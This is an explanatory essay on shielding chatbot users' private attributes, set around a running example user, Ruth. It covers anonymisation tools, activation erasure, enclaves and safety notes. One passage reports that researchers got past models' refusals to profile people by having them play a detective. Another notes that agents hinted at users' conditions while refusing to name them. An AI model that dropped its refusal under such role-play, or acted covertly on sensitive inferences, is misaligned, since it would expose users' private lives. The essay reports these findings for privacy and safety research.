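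Questions are different, as Ruth's three messages show. She could drop Wednesday's remark about being awake at 4 a.m. without changing the answers to her other two messages. With the earlier made-up figures, this would halve the odds that she had been in a crash, from 4:5 to 2:5. Leaving out the junction instead would lower them to 2:25, but the chatbot might then route her through it. Replacing "sertraline" with "my prescription" would hide her depression but lose the warning about bleeding. Even the 4 a.m. remark has some value, because a careful model could use it to detect that she is struggling.

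### Letting a model do the rewriting

Older anonymisation tools look for identifiers such as names and addresses, so they miss clues like a mention of a junction the writer avoids. *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (2025) describes a newer method, adversarial anonymisation, in which one language model rewrites a text and a second tries to infer the writer's attributes from the result. If the second model succeeds, the first rewrites the text again.

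If these models run on a company's servers, the user has to reveal the original text to that company. *GRASP* (2026) avoids this by training one small model to do the rewriting, the attack and the quality check, so everything can run on the user's own machine.

Wang, Taft and colleagues also tested two automatic tools on their comments. ChatGPT, with a simple prompt, blocked the inference in 50% of cases. Rescriber, which detects and replaces explicit personal information, found something to change in 78% of the comments. It blocked the inference in 24% of those comments when it used placeholders and in 12% when it used more general terms. In one case it changed "my wife" to "a family member", and the model still inferred that the writer was probably married.

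ChatGPT made a similar mistake with a ghost story about the Residenz in Munich. It wrote "a famous palace" but kept the details about the executed monarch and the ornate halls, and these were enough to identify the city. Even a rewrite that passes the test is only safe from models about as good as the one that tested it.

Dash and colleagues built a tool called Attribution Shield to keep sensitive facts out of ChatGPT's memory. It predicts what ChatGPT might store from a message, warns the user, and suggests a less personal version, such as "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" instead of "I really need to quit smoking cannabis." They report that over 94% of its rewrites prevented attribution to the user.

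This figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it comes from about 36 messages and GPT-4o only judged which of two versions attributed less to the user. Someone who asks how to quit cannabis still gives a model good reason to think they smoke it. The rewrite may well prevent a stored memory that the user wants to quit, but the study did not test whether it also prevents the inference that they smoke.

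The researchers judged that ChatGPT's answers remained as useful for 87% to 91% of the rewrites, depending on how they set up the tool. In one published example of a failure, a user gave her weight, symptoms and a blood test result, but one version of the tool reduced this to a question about whether a user could have diabetes, without the details needed to answer it.

For Ruth, a good rewrite would be "Is it safe to combine ibuprofen and sertraline?" She would get the warning, and ChatGPT would be less likely to record that she takes sertraline. But rewriting would be dangerous in a crisis. Turning "I keep thinking about suicide" into a general question about suicidal thoughts would hide the clearest sign that the user needed help. A rewriting tool should therefore check for such statements first and show a helpline itself.

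### Erasing an attribute inside the model

A provider could instead leave the message alone and remove the attribute from the model's activations. In the simplest method, researchers find a direction u, of length 1, along which a probe can read the attribute. They then subtract the part of the activations h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · u)u

Afterwards h′ · u is zero for every user, so a probe that reads along u gives the same output for everyone. But the attribute may also be encoded in other directions, and later layers can recompute it from the rest of the conversation. Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg demonstrated the first problem in 2019 with lists of numbers that represent single words. After other researchers removed the direction associated with gender, a classifier could still tell stereotypically male words from stereotypically female ones 89% of the time, compared with 98% before.

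Steering is no more reliable, since Neplenbroek and colleagues' attempt to remove models' assumptions about users mostly backfired.

Only someone who runs the model can erase information from its activations, so users would have to trust the provider to do it. Erasure might reduce biased replies, but it does little against misuse while the transcript still contains the clues. It would also remove protection, because a model that couldn't represent Ruth's distress couldn't respond to it.

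### Training models to decline

Developers can also train a model to refuse requests to profile people. This stops casual misuse, but a small change in the request can get around the refusal. Zhan and colleagues did so by telling the models to play a detective.

*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) tries to let users trigger such refusals themselves. It combines anonymising a text, guided by the words and the chain of reasoning that led a model to the attribute, with searching for changes to the text that make a model refuse to infer anything. Users don't have to trust whoever reads the text, but they do depend on which model that person uses, since someone with an open-weight model could retrain it to stop refusing.

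A model that refuses to name an attribute may still act on it, like the agents that hinted at conditions in their messages without naming them. Refusing to infer anything would be worse for safety, because recognising that someone is in danger often requires an inference. Developers would have to train the model to distinguish a stranger's request to profile Ruth from its own need to understand her.

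### Showing users the profile

A dashboard like the Harvard one lets users correct wrong inferences, which hiding or erasing clues cannot do reliably. But the dashboard has to cover the right attributes, and the provider would need to check that changing an inference on it also changes the AI's replies.

Correcting a profile can also make it more useful to people who would misuse it. If Ruth tells the chatbot that the despair it noticed was her mother's, the provider has better information about both of them. A correction feature therefore limits misuse only if users can also restrict how the profile is used. Another risk is that a person in crisis could change "distressed" to "calm" on the dashboard. The chatbot could accept such corrections and still respond to anything the user said explicitly about self-harm.

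Seeing a profile of themselves might also make people more careful. In *The Neighborhood*, Yu, Simón and Wilson had more than 250 people use a simulated social network, then offered them a report on what a language model had inferred from their activity. A majority said they expected to think more carefully about what they revealed online, but the researchers did not measure whether they did. Being more careful may not help much anyway, since few people could hide a clue even when they knew what it revealed.

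### Processing that the provider cannot see

A chatbot that runs entirely on a user's phone sends no messages to a provider, so the provider has none to sell or leak. The user still has to trust the app and the phone's maker, and anyone who can unlock the phone may be able to read the conversation. The phone could detect suicidal statements and show a helpline, but its model would be smaller than one a data centre can run, and a reviewer could step in only if the app sent data off the phone.

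Confidential computing allows a large model to run on a remote server while keeping the messages from the company that operates it. The server decrypts them only inside an enclave, a protected part of the hardware. Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025), in *Mind the Trust Gap*, describe a version with four steps:

1. The user's device and the enclave agree on a temporary key.
2. The enclave proves that it is genuine hardware running in protected mode, which is called attestation.
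3. The device and the enclave exchange encrypted messages, with safeguards against forgery and replay.
4. The model reads the message and writes its reply inside the enclave.

They found that this caused negligible delay with a large enough model, such as one with 32 billion parameters.

Meta described a commercial version for WhatsApp in *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) and has since used it for Incognito Chat, its mode for temporary conversations. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* promises that nobody, including Meta, can read these conversations. The founder of the messaging app Signal launched a similar chatbot, Confer. According to heise online's *Confer*, the chatbot's source code is public, but it is unclear which language model it uses.

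Such promises can easily fail. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that a pre-launch audit of WhatsApp's system found 28 problems, eight of them serious. In attestation, the user's app checks a fingerprint of the enclave's software before sending anything. But WhatsApp's system loaded some settings after taking the fingerprint. A malicious employee could have used these settings to run extra code that recorded every message, without changing the fingerprint.

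The proof of identity was also not tied to the current connection. An attacker who broke into one enclave once could have copied its proof and keys, set up a fake server, and received users' messages indefinitely. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 of the problems completely and four partly, and left eight minor ones unfixed. The auditors consider the approach sound if companies get the details right, but they note that outside researchers need to be able to rebuild the software to verify it, which remains difficult.

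Confidential computing also makes some safety measures harder. In *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private*, eWeek asks who can scrutinise an AI system when even the company cannot see what users asked. If an incognito chatbot encouraged someone to hurt themselves, Meta would have no transcript to learn from, and the person's family might have no evidence. A crisis detector could still run inside the enclave and show a helpline. But alerting a friend after human review, as OpenAI's Trusted Contact does, would require a way to release part of the conversation from the enclave.

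An enclave also does not limit what the software inside it can do. A company's software could use Ruth's messages to choose her ads without any employee seeing the messages. To rule that out, outsiders would have to inspect the code and confirm that the enclave was running that version.

### Sending out a signal instead of the text

Some providers are trying to detect danger across conversations without reading them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts two approaches for business customers. Anthropic required customers who wanted its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to let it keep their data for 30 days. It has since announced an alternative that lets them keep the data on their own servers or with certain cloud companies.

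OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across related interactions while the text stays on the customer's servers or in storage that only the customer's keys can unlock. OpenAI's staff receive an alert with a category and a severity level. The customer sees the full alert and can share the text to appeal. The announcement gives no figures on how many dangerous patterns the system finds or how many alerts are wrong.

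The system is designed to catch misuse such as cyberattacks. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that it does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans. The system would also work less well for people in distress, because a label like "cyberattack, severe" reveals little about anyone's private life, but "self-harm, severe" reveals what Ruth would most want to keep private. Withholding her words would still help, but the provider would also have to limit how it used the label.

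### What users accept

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* reports how 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States responded to inferences drawn from their own chats. The researchers built a tool that extracted facts from the users' exported histories, inferred further traits, and linked each inference to the messages behind it. Each participant rated about 12 inferences. They chose half themselves, and the tool selected the other half from those it classified as most sensitive.

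Participants were more curious than upset. Their comfort averaged 4.0 out of 5 across 215 inferences, though 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one. Comfort was lowest, averaging 1.74, for inferences they found both intrusive and surprising. One participant said "Oh, my God, it knows" when she read that she might be socially isolated.

Participants did not find every accurate inference acceptable. They rated 166 of the inferences as accurate but thought 23 of these were not worth the system knowing. Some objected that the tool had turned a single task into a lasting trait, such as an interest in acting inferred from brainstorming for a course.

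Comfort depended heavily on who would use an inference and why.

| Use | All inferences | About relationships | About interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's provider improves conversations | 3.75 | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| Advertisers target ads | 2.58 | 2.09 | 2.89 |
| Outside tools act for the user | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.61 |

Each question paired one recipient with one purpose, so it is unclear from the numbers which of the two mattered more. A provider's use of the inferences for its own ads might score closer to the first row or the second. In the interviews, one participant worried that advertisers could exploit something the participant had always suffered from. But another found ads less intrusive than a chatbot that changed how it talked to them, as it would in giving Ruth a gentler reply.

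Participants wanted to correct wrong inferences, restrict the use of accurate ones, and let temporary ones expire. Several wanted the provider to ask before sharing anything with another company. The researchers caution that constant requests for approval could become a burden.

The sample was small, fairly young and very familiar with AI, and the tool's inferences were not ChatGPT's own. More importantly, no question covered using an inference to protect someone in crisis, so the study cannot show whether people would accept a safety note about themselves.

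### A safety note from trigger to deletion

A provider could combine several of these safeguards in one design. Suppose Ruth, a week after asking about ibuprofen, writes that she has been thinking about killing herself.

1. **Trigger.** The chatbot responds with care and offers a helpline. A separate program writes a note because she stated a risk explicitly. Insomnia or an antidepressant would not be enough for a note, although the chatbot could still take them into account during a conversation.
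2. **Content.** The note records the type and level of risk, whether it concerns the user or someone else, and an expiry date. It links to the message that caused it but contains no quotation or diagnosis.
3. **Notice.** The chatbot tells Ruth about the note, and she can read, correct or delete it.
4. **Storage.** The provider encrypts the note with its own key and keeps it in a separate database. The systems for ads, personalisation and training have no access.
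5. **Use.** If a later message raises a concern, a safety program reads the note and tells the chatbot to take extra care. Each reading leaves an entry in a log that staff cannot alter.
6. **Deletion.** After 30 days the system destroys the key, which makes the note and any backup copies unreadable. Only a new explicit statement can start another note.

OpenAI's safety summaries are the closest published equivalent to this design. The table compares the two, based on what OpenAI has announced, and shows which steps an outsider could verify.

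| Step | How an outsider could check it | What OpenAI has announced |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Send known messages from test accounts and see which produce a note | Covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others; no detailed criteria |
| Content | Read the test accounts' notes | Short and factual; no format given |
| Notice | Look in the account's settings | Nothing on whether users can see or correct the notes |
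| Storage | Inspect the system, or check attested code | Not for general personalisation; nothing on ads, training or where notes are kept |
| Use | Compare replies with those to a new account; inspect the log | Only when relevant to a serious safety concern |
| Deletion | Test whether the extra caution ends after 30 days; inspect the system for copies | Kept for "a limited time" |

If a test account with memory switched off still receives unusually cautious replies on day 31, some record of the risk has probably survived. Normal replies would not prove that no copy exists, because an unused copy does not affect them. An auditor with access to the system could look for copies but might still miss one.

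Each limit in this design reduces protection. Requiring an explicit statement before a note is made excludes people who only hint at their despair. Ruth could delete the note just when she was most at risk, and knowing about it might make her less willing to confide. The thirty-day period is arbitrary. Shortening it would lose useful warnings, but extending it would keep a sensitive label for less and less benefit.

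Deleting the note achieves little if the transcript remains, so Ruth would also need a way to delete the conversation or have it expire. That would remove material that could help investigators, and California's Adam's Law will forbid it for some records of children at risk.

### Can a company reverse its promises?

Most of these limits are policies, which a new owner or a company short of money can change. Character.AI's privacy promises were due to end with its sale, and OpenAI loosened its rules on ads in health conversations within months of launching them. In *Your data*, OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention, its strictest offer to businesses, from specific customers for particular models after written notice. In some cases, its staff could then read conversations that its classifiers had flagged.

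Contracts are one answer to this problem. A large business can negotiate what happens to its data and claim damages if the provider breaks the agreement. Ruth accepted standard terms she had no part in writing, so a contract protects her much less.

Laws can bind a new owner as well as the old one. The EU's rule on purpose limitation still applies when a company changes owners, and Utah's ban on ads based on messages to therapy chatbots applies even if users consent. But legislators can amend a law, and regulators have rarely examined how chatbot providers use what they infer about users.

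Audits can show whether a company does what it promises, but only for the version the auditors examined. The WhatsApp audit took place before launch, so it does not cover later changes. Regular audits would be more useful, particularly if auditors could publish their findings without the company's permission.

Technical limits are harder to reverse quietly than policies. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who works on private infrastructure at OpenAI, argues that encryption and attestation give stronger guarantees than policy alone, and that outsiders can audit them. He or she also lists software updates among the unsolved challenges. A new owner could release a version of the enclave software that copies every message. Users' apps could refuse any version missing from a public list, but the same owner would usually control the app and could update that too. Independent researchers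 might notice the change, but users could leave only if they heard about it in time.

A new owner cannot recover a note if the company has destroyed the note's encryption key and kept neither a readable copy nor the conversation it was based on. Deletion does not stop the owner from building a new profile the next day, but Ruth could then decide whether to keep using the chatbot.
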